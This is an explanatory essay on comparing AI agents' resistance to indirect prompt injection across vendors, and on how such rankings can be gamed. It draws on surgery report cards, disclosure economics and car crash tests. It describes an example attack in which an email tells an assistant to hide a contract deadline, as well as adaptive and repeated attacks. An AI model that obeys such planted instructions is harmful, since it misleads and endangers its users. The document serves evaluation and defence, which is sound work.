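# Fair Security Comparisons of AI Agents from Different Vendors, and How to Keep Them from Being Gamed

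## What a security comparison of AI agents measures

In an AI agent, an AI model plans and acts through tools such as a browser, a command shell or an email account. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A security comparison measures how often such attacks succeed against agents from several vendors.

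Buyers and governments have reasons to want these figures. When the US government consulted on agent security in early 2026, commenters widely agreed that security concerns were a barrier to adoption (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, 2026). The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "consumer comparison" among the purposes of its security evaluations.

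The value of such figures depends on the answers to three questions: what testers must hold equal when they compare products that differ in model, software and settings; how a vendor can tune its product to the test without making it any harder to hijack; and whether publishing a ranking improves security at all. Those answers depend on exactly what the figures count.

### Model, harness, settings and safeguards

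The model is only one part of an agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST defines an agent system as one or more generative models plus the software that equips them with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Engineers often call that software the harness. It gives the model its instructions, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

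This mild example of where an attack can succeed or fail is adapted from a scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. The assistant opens the inbox and reads the emails, including a marketing email that contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

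The attack is possible because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the untrusted data into a single input for the model, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains. Several things could still stop it. The model may have learned in training to ignore instructions inside an email. The harness may let the assistant read messages but not change them, so it cannot mark anything as read even if it tries to follow the email's instructions. A classifier may catch the email before it reaches the model, or an approval prompt may ask the user to confirm the change. Classifiers, approval prompts and sandboxes are safeguards, meaning protections outside the model.

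A security test measures a whole configuration: the model version, its reasoning effort, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the permissions and the safeguards. If any of these changes, the old result may no longer apply. Researchers sometimes remove parts of the configuration on purpose. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), for example, queried Google's Gemini models with the safety classifiers and other defences outside the model switched off. That is a reasonable way to study a model, but a buyer assessing a finished product needs a test with its defences running.

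### What counts as a successful attack

The email example is one scenario. It has a legitimate task (check for urgent mail), an attacker's goal (hide the deadline) and an entry point where the attacker's text reaches the agent (the body of the marketing email). Testers run many such scenarios and report an attack success rate. That term can mean either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

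Success rates per attempt and per scenario can give very different comparisons of the same models. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. Counted by scenario, they broke Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37, less than a threefold difference. Both counts are correct, but each can change even when the product does not. The per-attempt rate falls when many unskilled people try and fail, and the per-scenario rate rises with the number of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts, compared with 12,000 for Claude Opus 4.5.

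A per-attempt rate also doesn't predict how often hijacks will happen in ordinary use. Most outside inputs carry no attack, and real attackers usually know less than the competitors, who could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even 0.5% is serious because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That is fair as a warning, but not as an estimate of how many hijacks to expect.

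Testers also define a successful attack differently. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message. ASB, a widely used agent benchmark, counts an attack as successful once the agent calls a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. Between 5% and 28% of the successes under that rule include a refusal, according to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026).

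Work on jailbreaks, attacks in which a chatbot's own user tries to get a forbidden answer out of it, shows most clearly how much the judging rule can matter. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. One chatbot had often just translated the request back into English.

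### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is one that testers write in advance and replay unchanged against every product. Using the same text does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a vendor may have trained its model on that attack or a similar one, which would make the test easier for its product.

Real attackers can look for weaknesses in the particular product they target. Testers imitate this with adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to how the product behaves. CAISI measured the difference this makes on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, using AgentDojo, an open test framework from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the same model on one set of user tasks and tried them on tasks they had kept aside. The new attacks succeeded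 81% of the time.

Adaptive attackers can make a comparison unfair because, depending on how they were built, they may work better against one target than another. The security firm Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models and then used it on another developer's model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives the results, therefore advises caution in comparing them across models.

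### Repeated attempts

A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Let each attempt on a scenario succeed with probability p, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 - p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues give the case of p = 1%, where the chance of a success climbs to about 60% after 90 attempts.

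The formula is correct for a single scenario but gives the wrong result when applied to an average over many scenarios. Suppose two agents are tested on the same 20 scenarios. Attacks on Agent A succeed 5% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on Agent B always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 19. Both agents have an average attack success rate of 5% on a single attempt.

| Attempts per scenario | Agent A: expected share of scenarios lost | Agent B: share of scenarios lost |
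|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

Putting the shared average of 5% into the formula predicts 40% for both agents after ten attempts, which is correct for A but eight times the true figure for B. The right procedure is to apply the formula to each scenario separately and then average the results. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out this procedure for the parallel case of models that get several tries at a problem. If attempts are independent, using the average p never understates the share of scenarios lost, and overstates it whenever k is above one and p varies between scenarios. This is because (1 - p)^k is a convex function of p, so its average over scenarios can never be lower than its value at the average p.

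B is more secure than A against a persistent attacker who might strike anywhere, and its vendor has only one weakness to fix. But a customer whose daily work is B's bad scenario would be much better off with A. Customers therefore can't determine which agent is more secure for them from an average over scenarios.

Real agents lie between A and B. CAISI tried five attacker goals, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to copying and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. With a 57% success rate per attempt, the formula gives practically 100% after 25 attempts. Some of the attacks kept failing despite repeated attempts.

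The attack success rate over many attempts depends mostly on how many scenarios have a per-attempt success probability close to zero. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model how these probabilities vary with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. The share of scenarios in which all N attempts fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(-α). With α = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value. Using 100 attempts per request, they could forecast the jailbreak success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also observed a reversal like the one between A and B in real tests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method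 was behind another on the first attempt but ahead of it by the fifteenth.

Measuring the small probabilities takes many runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimator for one task, which is the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from N recorded runs, that contain at least one success. If no run succeeded, the estimate is zero for every k, but the true probability may not be. Even if 25 independent attempts at a scenario all fail, the success probability per attempt could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence. A tester would have to run B's 19 clean scenarios a great many times to tell them apart from A's.

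The assumption of independence can also fail. Twenty near-copies of one attack are much less useful than twenty different ones, and an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. One remedy is to count outcomes directly instead of using the formula. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports the share of scenarios in which none of the first k adaptive attempts succeeded. A tester who sees the results first can still choose a value of k that makes the agent look safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that testers set the number of attempts beforehand and publish both the per-attempt and cumulative rates.

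### Security and usefulness

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *AgentDojo* (2024) therefore pairs the attack success rate with two measures of usefulness: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, and the share it completes correctly and without harmful side effects during an attack.

Some defended agents come close to an agent that refuses everything. In *CT0* (2026), 16 of 64 attacks succeeded against the unguarded agent, and none succeeded after a simple text filter was added. The filter also reduced the number of tasks the agent finished under attack from 42 of 64 to 18. *AgentBouncer* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a defence interfered with about 72% of harmless tool calls, so the agent completed only one of 85 programming tasks with no attack present. Such false alarms get in the user's way every day, even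 if no attacker ever appears.

An agent can also look more secure because it is cautious. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports one set of trials with an attack success rate of zero, but the transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete, so part of its apparent security came from not acting.

The measured trade-off between security and usefulness depends on the tasks the tester chooses. *Kairos* (2026) describes a defence that cut attack success in AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the 82.7% it completed without the defence. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack with the same defence, compared with 55.5% without it.

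*Beyond the Payload* (2026) combines security and usefulness in a "Safe-Useful Rate", the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails. When users asked coding agents to run a project's tests, the agents finished the job in 68.7% of runs but finished it safely in only 34.9%. The combined rate gives the same low score to a safe but useless agent as to a capable but easily hijacked one, so a buyer needs the separate figures too. Vendors will also respond to whichever figure appears in the ranking. Anthropic warns developers that one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimization. A ranking based only on attack success would reward a vendor for making its agent more hesitant.

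## Theory: why a published score invites work on the score

Suppose two vendors enter their agents in a security ranking whose test cases are public. At first, attacks succeed against Vendor A's agent in 20% of cases and against Vendor B's in 10%. Vendor A then works on the public cases until attacks succeed in only 2% of them. When a tester tries both agents on held-out cases, which neither vendor has seen, attacks succeed against Vendor A's agent more than 2% of the time.

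| | Public cases | Held-out cases | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, before tuning | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Vendor A, after tuning | 2% | 17% | 15 points |
| Vendor B | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The held-out gap is the attack success rate on held-out cases minus the rate on cases the vendor could see. A now leads the public ranking, but B leads on the held-out cases, so a buyer who switches from B to A because of the public ranking raises the success rate of new attacks from 10% to 17%.

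Three of the eighteen points carried over to the held-out cases, so A's work had some value. The figures from before the tuning matter too, because if A had started at 20% on the public cases and 35% on the held-out ones, a 15-point gap would only have meant that the held-out cases were harder.

### How a score comes apart from its target

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

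The mildest, which they call regressional, needs no misconduct. If a score is the true quality plus some random error, then picking the top scorer also picks for lucky errors, and the winner is usually somewhat worse than its score. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), this effect is very weak when errors follow a normal distribution. But when large errors are common enough that their distribution has a thicker power-law tail than that of the true quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores. Heavy tuning by a few vendors could produce errors of this kind, because the vendors with the largest errors would also have the top scores.

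In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among agents that lose 10% to 40% of cases, a lower loss rate may well reflect better resistance. But a rate near zero may have another cause, such as the agent hardly acting at all.

In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to measure, as when a teacher alters grades or a vendor blocks the exact wording of the public attacks. The adversarial variant adds a second party with its own goals. The tester wants secure agents and the vendor wants sales, so the vendor looks for whatever raises the score with the least effort. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result of such incentives a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

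### Effort follows the reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how strongly an employer should reward measured performance when only some of a worker's tasks can be measured. A tester deciding how strongly to reward an imperfect score faces the same question, which Goodhart's law doesn't cover. The paper begins with proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop developing pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

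In the simplest version of the model, the worker divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task, and how burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on the total effort. Only the measured task can earn a bonus, so any bonus, however small, moves all the effort to that task. Without a bonus, the worker is willing to work a certain number of hours and split them as the employer asks. If the job is worth nothing to the employer without the unmeasured task, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

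For an agent vendor, the bonus is the extra sales from a higher ranking. The measured task is patching the public cases, and the unmeasured task is hardening the agent against unlisted attacks. Taken literally, the model implies that publishing no ranking would be better than ranking agents on public cases.

That conclusion depends on the two tasks being pure rivals for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also solve a more general case. For a worker indifferent to risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

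α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C₁₂ is how much extra measured work raises the cost to the worker of doing more unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how fast that cost rises as the worker does more unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly below zero, but when one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁. If patching known attacks gives a vendor tools and training data that also help against unknown ones, a public ranking could be worth having.

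### When hidden or rotating cases restore the incentive

A tester can also change which work the score rewards. Suppose Vendor A can spend a fixed budget in one of two ways. Patching cuts its attack success rate by s points on cases it has seen and by e points on all others. General hardening cuts the rate by g points everywhere. If A has seen a share f of the scored cases in advance, patching improves its score by fs + (1 − f)e, and hardening improves it by g. When g lies between e and s, hardening is the better way to raise the score if

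f < (g − e)/(s − e)

In the example, s is 18 and e is 3. If general hardening would have gained 8 points on the same budget, the threshold is 5/15, or one third. Patching gains more on a fully public test (18 points against 8), and hardening gains more on a fully held-out test (8 points against 3). A mixed test favours hardening only if A has seen less than a third of the cases.

Rotation works more slowly. Suppose the tester publishes the cases after each round and replaces half of them before the next. In the round that follows, patching still earns A 10.5 points against 8 for hardening. But as the patched cases drop out of the test, the same patches earn only 6.75 points a round later and 4.9 the round after that, while the hardening earns 8 each time. After those three rounds, hardening is ahead in total, 24 points to about 22. A vendor that cares only about the score at its next launch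 will not wait that long, and the tester would have to replace more than two thirds of the cases every round to change its choice.

This arrangement can fail in several ways. If nobody knows how to harden an agent in general, so that g is no larger than e, hiding the cases can't make vendors do it. The cases may also not stay secret, because testing an agent that runs on the vendor's servers sends them to the vendor, which could log them. And if the tester writes the hidden cases from the same templates as the public ones, patches for the public cases will also work on the hidden ones but not on real attacks, so the held-out gap will be misleadingly small.

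The hidden set also has to be large. With 100 independent hidden cases per agent, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 4.8 points, so B's seven-point lead could easily be luck. With 400 cases per agent, the standard error is about 2.4 points.

### The heart-surgery report cards

In heart surgery, published scores improved while some patients did worse. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992 with rates for hospitals and individual surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out. So they could improve their scores by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

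Death rates among bypass patients can't separate these explanations, because surgeons choose whom to operate on. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) therefore followed elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little say in who arrives. Using records of about 1.77 million such patients from 1987 to 1994, the study compared the change in the two states after the report cards with the change elsewhere.

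Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states, by roughly 4% to 5% on measures of hospital use in the year before surgery, but heart-attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but only on less ill patients. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%. Deaths in this sicker group rose significantly under one assumed starting date for the New York report card but not under another.

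Earlier studies had looked only at bypass patients and credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care. When Dranove and colleagues did the same, mortality within a year seemed to fall by about one percentage point. The bypass patients correspond to A's public cases, and the heart-attack patients to the held-out ones.

There are fair objections to the study. It covers at most the first four years of the programmes, and Dranove and colleagues say the long-run benefits could be large. Heart-attack patients make up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, so the study leaves open what happened to the rest. The report cards also seem to have helped match patients to hospitals, since teaching hospitals treated more of the severely ill. When the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients still appeared, but the rise in spending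 was no longer significant.

Later work suggests that publishing scores can produce real effort as well as gaming. In *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) separated Pennsylvania surgeons' wish to do well from their interest in profit, and found that they responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance as to profit incentives. Chen and Meinecke, as summarised in Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), found both quality improvement and patient selection when report cards were public. The nearest equivalent to turning away sick patients would be an agent that declines difficult tasks, or a vendor that enters only a locked-down configuration in the test.

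### The case for publishing, and what it assumes

Economists also have a strong argument that sellers will reveal their quality without any ranking. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say anything true about the number inside. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. The seller's best policy is therefore to state the exact number.

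When several vendors can publish security results, the most secure one does so to stand out. The next most secure then publishes to avoid being mistaken for a less secure one, and this continues until only the least secure vendor stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer treats every omission as bad news, so the salesman discloses everything.

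*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this result, and several fail for agent security. One is that sellers know their own quality, but no vendor knows how its agent will fare against attacks not yet invented. A vendor with bad results can also withhold them and pass for one that never ran the test. A legal duty to publish could make this worse, because a firm that must disclose every finding may choose to look for fewer, as Dranove and Jin note of drug companies and side effects.

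Grossman also assumes that buyers can check a seller's statement for free after the sale. He contrasts such statements with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify. A claim that an agent is hard to hijack is more like the doctor's. Where quality is hard to verify, his alternative is a warranty against breakdown, which costs low-quality sellers more to offer. But a warranty only helps if the buyer notices the breakdown, and a hijacked email assistant may leave no sign that it hid a message.

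Buyers also have different priorities. One may care most about attacks through email, and another about finishing long programming tasks. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, both good and bad sellers may disclose nothing, even if disclosure costs nothing.

Staying silent also need not make a vendor look bad. Harbaugh and To (2005) found that, with pass-fail certificates and letter grades, unravelling is no longer assured once buyers have any information of their own, however unreliable. They also found that only 6 of 128 academics at universities that grant doctorates used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings, compared with 33 of 121 elsewhere. A famous vendor might likewise skip security certificates that lesser-known rivals display.

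Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only k facts out of N, the salesman can do best by reporting the k most favourable. A vendor with results from twenty security tests would therefore show its best two to a buyer who reads only two.

Even complete disclosure would not correct the ranking of A and B, because a vendor can improve its score on the public cases without improving as much against new attacks. Vendor A's 2% is accurate for the public cases but misleading about new attacks.

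### Who pays the tester

An outside tester can produce the held-out figure but needs an income. Alessandro Lizzeri, in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), found that a monopoly certifier may do best to reveal only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and that it can still capture much of the gain from trade. For example, *Coarse Grades*, a paper on certification, says that Underwriters Laboratories awards pass-fail safety labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. A pass-fail verdict leaves sellers little reason to bribe the certifier for a better grade, but *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that sellers have an incentive to invest in quality only if buyers get more information.

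Competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure in Lizzeri's model, but the record of credit ratings is less encouraging. Bond issuers choose and pay the agency that rates them, which gives the agency a reason to be generous. Issuers can also shop around for the best rating. Dranove and Jin cite work by Skreta and Veldkamp showing that published ratings can be biased even when every agency's own estimates are unbiased. Suppose three honest testers measure an agent whose true attack success rate is 10%, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the vendor publishes only the lowest result, the published rate will average about 7.5%.

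A tester's concern for its reputation may not keep it from inflating ratings. In the models that Dranove and Jin review, agencies inflate ratings more when more buyers take them at face value, and an agency may build trust with accurate ratings to exploit it later. Charging buyers instead of sellers removes the reason to please sellers. But people who haven't paid can often infer the rating from prices or from what others buy, so the tester may struggle to earn enough.

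Paid certification can still be better than none. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* describes a model in which a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve quality, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

The sponsor of an agent ranking could check a paid tester by submitting an agent with a known weakness and seeing whether the tester reports it. Vehicle emissions inspectors are supervised in a similar way. They can win business by gaining a reputation for easy passes, so many local motor vehicle departments test them anonymously.

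## Crash tests: how the rules work and how carmakers built to them

Car buyers have had published crash results since 1979, so carmakers have had more than four decades to learn which changes improve a rating. The first results showed that carmakers were already building cars to a known test, though the test was then a legal requirement and not a rating.

### From a legal minimum to public ratings

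Under US safety rules in the late 1970s, new cars were tested by crashing them head-on into a barrier at 30 mph. Joan Claybrook, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), assumed that carmakers ran their own tests 4 or 5 mph faster, to allow for differences between cars from the same production line. In a speech published by the Australian road-safety body NRSPP, she recalled the president of General Motors admitting in 1978 that his company tested at 31 mph.

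Claybrook couldn't raise the speed of the legally required crash test above 30 mph any time soon, because the government had only just settled its airbag rule after ten years of controversy. But NHTSA could crash cars at 35 mph and publish the results. A crash at 35 mph has 36% more energy than one at 30, because energy grows with the square of speed. The programme had no money of its own, so NHTSA ran its enforcement tests at 35 mph and repeated them at 30 only for the cars that failed.

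NHTSA ran the first test on 21 May 1979 and released the first results that October, according to Car Safety Dance (2012), a hobbyist's history. A car passed if both front-seat dummies had a chest deceleration below 60 g and a head injury criterion (HIC) below 1,000. To get the HIC, engineers take the head's average deceleration over the worst short stretch of the crash, raise it to the power 2.5 and multiply by the length of the stretch in seconds. An average of 60 g over 0.036 seconds gives about 1,000. The driver dummies in the 1979 tests had an average HIC of 1,223.

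The news agency UPI reported around January 1980 that only five of 48 models had passed every test. Claybrook said this was because carmakers had designed most of their cars to meet the 30 mph requirement "and not much more".

Industry leaders complained in person to Claybrook's boss, the Secretary of Transportation. But 450,000 viewers of a television talk show asked for the free booklet of results. The scheme became the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which replaced pass and fail with one to five stars in the 1990s. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, began publishing ratings from a different crash test. NHTSA drove the whole front of the car into a wall, while the IIHS barrier met only 40% of the car's width, leaving less of the structure to absorb the impact.

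Europe followed on 4 February 1997, when Euro NCAP published results for seven small cars. Its backers included the UK and Swedish governments (Global NCAP, *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, 2017). The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three of four possible stars, four other cars earned two, and the Rover 100, one of Britain's best-selling small cars, earned one. The frontal crash pushed the Rover's windscreen pillar back by 488 mm and its steering wheel by 312 mm, and split the driver's door apart (Euro NCAP, 1997). According to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, Rover soon withdrew the car because the results had put off so many buyers. Its basic design dated from 1980, so it may have been near the end of production anyway.

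The British carmakers' trade body accused the testers of designing the tests so that cars would fail. The Independent's *Nice car* reports its spokesman's argument that nobody built cars to these standards, so the cars could not possibly meet them. Rover objected that the tests were too fast and more severe than the law required. Adrian Hobbs, of the laboratory that ran the tests, replied that testers had to consider speeds at which people were likely to die. The trade body's complaint about fairness had some merit, but it is also a good reason to trust the first round of results, since carmakers had had little chance to design cars for the tests.

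Manufacturers also claimed that no car could earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so five months later. The S40 was larger than the seven cars in the first round, so its result didn't show that a cheap small car could do the same.

### One test, step by step

The small-overlap front test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, shows how much a tester has to decide before anything hits a wall.

IIHS normally buys the car from a dealer, so the manufacturer can't prepare a special one. If a model comes in several body styles, IIHS usually picks the best-selling one. Optional equipment complicates the choice, because a carmaker would like credit for technology that few of its customers buy. The IIHS (2015) crash-prevention rating for the Ford F-150 pickup applied only to trucks with an optional warning system. Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that have such technology as standard.

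The car then hits a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph. The barrier overlaps 25% of the car's width on the driver's side, where a dummy representing an average-size man sits. This simulates a front corner hitting a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The test is hard because such a narrow impact bypasses a typical car's main front structure.

After the crash, engineers rate the car's structure by measuring how far the impact pushed parts such as the pedals, dashboard and steering column into the cabin. They also rate how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They give four more ratings for the risk of injury to the head and neck, the chest, the hip and thigh, and the lower leg and foot. They combine these six ratings into an overall grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

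Insurers pay for IIHS's work, so it doesn't depend on carmakers' fees, and NHTSA's programme runs on public money. Euro NCAP, however, lets carmakers sponsor tests of their own models. IIHS also accepts some test results from manufacturers. It based the F-150's rating in the older 40% overlap crash test on Ford's own data, under a scheme open to models whose previous generation had earned a good rating.

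### The side nobody tested

By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response to the small-overlap test, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. Those ratings all came from crashes on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) repeated the 40 mph crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, and only one of them got a good result.

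| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Structure on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Similar to driver's side |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Almost identical to driver's side |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Similar to driver's side |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Looked the same, but caved in substantially more |
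| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Looked the same, but caved in substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | Visibly different; 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | Visibly different; 13 inches more intrusion |

With the bumper covers off, engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on their two sides. In the crash, the RAV4's door opened and the Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off completely. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side only, which would not be visible.

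"One in seven" somewhat overstates how much carmakers were building to the test. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but it lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between crashes. Cars are also a little asymmetrical because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell. And because IIHS chose only cars with good driver-side ratings, it will have picked some that had been slightly lucky. The other four of the seven had a real structural gap, and a 13-inch difference is too large to be luck.

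IIHS also crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in the older 40% test, and both did well enough for a good rating. Other countries run that test too, and where people drive on the left, the driver sits on the other side of the car. A manufacturer selling worldwide therefore had to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and its programme tested only one side, so manufacturers had no such incentive for it. In that crash, the RAV4 protected one side better than the other.

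Manufacturers can reasonably defend fixing the driver's side first, because every car has a driver, many have no passenger, and IIHS had encouraged that order if it meant improving more models quickly. The ratings were also accurate for the crash they described. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014, and buyers had no way of knowing that a good rating covered only the driver's side. The experiment also can't show whether the driver-side work helped passengers a little or not at all, because that would require passenger-side crash tests of the older versions.

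IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. None of the midsize cars in the first official round had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Five of the seven small SUVs rated next earned a good rating, according to FenderBender (2018). These were not the same models as in 2016, so the results aren't a before-and-after comparison, but carmakers evidently could protect both seats. Ford, however, had reinforced only the driver's side of its Escape for the 2017 model year. The Escape was rated poor and had the worst structural damage in the group, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018).

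### Two versions of one truck

Ford had already shown that a carmaker can also target the version of a model testers are likely to choose. The 2015 F-150 came as a crew cab, with four full doors, and as an extended cab, with two full doors and two small ones. IIHS planned to test only the crew cab, which earned good ratings throughout and a safety award. Then, according to IIHS chief research officer David Zuby, "questions were raised" about the extended cab, and IIHS tested it too.

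The extended cab's structure earned a poor rating in the small-overlap crash. The crash drove the footwell and brake pedals 10 to 13 inches towards the dummy and jammed the dashboard against its lower legs. Photographs of the underside showed that this happened because Ford had added reinforcing parts to the crew cab's front frame but not to the extended cab's.

The overall rating was marginal rather than poor because the dummy's injury readings were fairly low, with good results for the head and chest in both trucks. If IIHS had scored only the dummy's injuries, the difference between the cabs would have looked much smaller. NHTSA's ratings showed no difference, since both versions had five stars for front and side crashes. A buyer who checked both programmes would also have found a safety award for one of the body styles.

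Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the crew cab because that version made up 83% of the F-150's retail sales, and that the other cabs would get the same treatment for 2016. Starting with the version most people buy is sensible if resources are limited, but the 83% figure leaves out fleet sales, and extended cabs made up 43% of all 2013-model pickups in the insurers' database. Zuby pointed out that the extended F-150 alone outsold many of the cars IIHS rates. Consumer Reports noted that Ford added the parts, including wheel blockers and stronger door-hinge pillars, to the 2016 extended cab. IIHS decided to test more than one version of other large pickups.

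### Cheating is something else

Ford and Toyota didn't break any rules. They sold the cars that IIHS tested, and drivers got the protection that the ratings indicated. A carmaker cheats when the tested car differs from the cars it sells, or when its car behaves differently because it has detected a test.

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, did the first. In April 2023 it disclosed that it had altered the door linings of cars used in side-collision tests. This affected about 88,000 vehicles, most of them Toyota-branded. In December an outside committee reported 174 further irregularities, and the number of affected models grew to 64. In some crash tests, Daihatsu had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the crash sensor used in the cars it sold. The committee largely blamed very tight development schedules.

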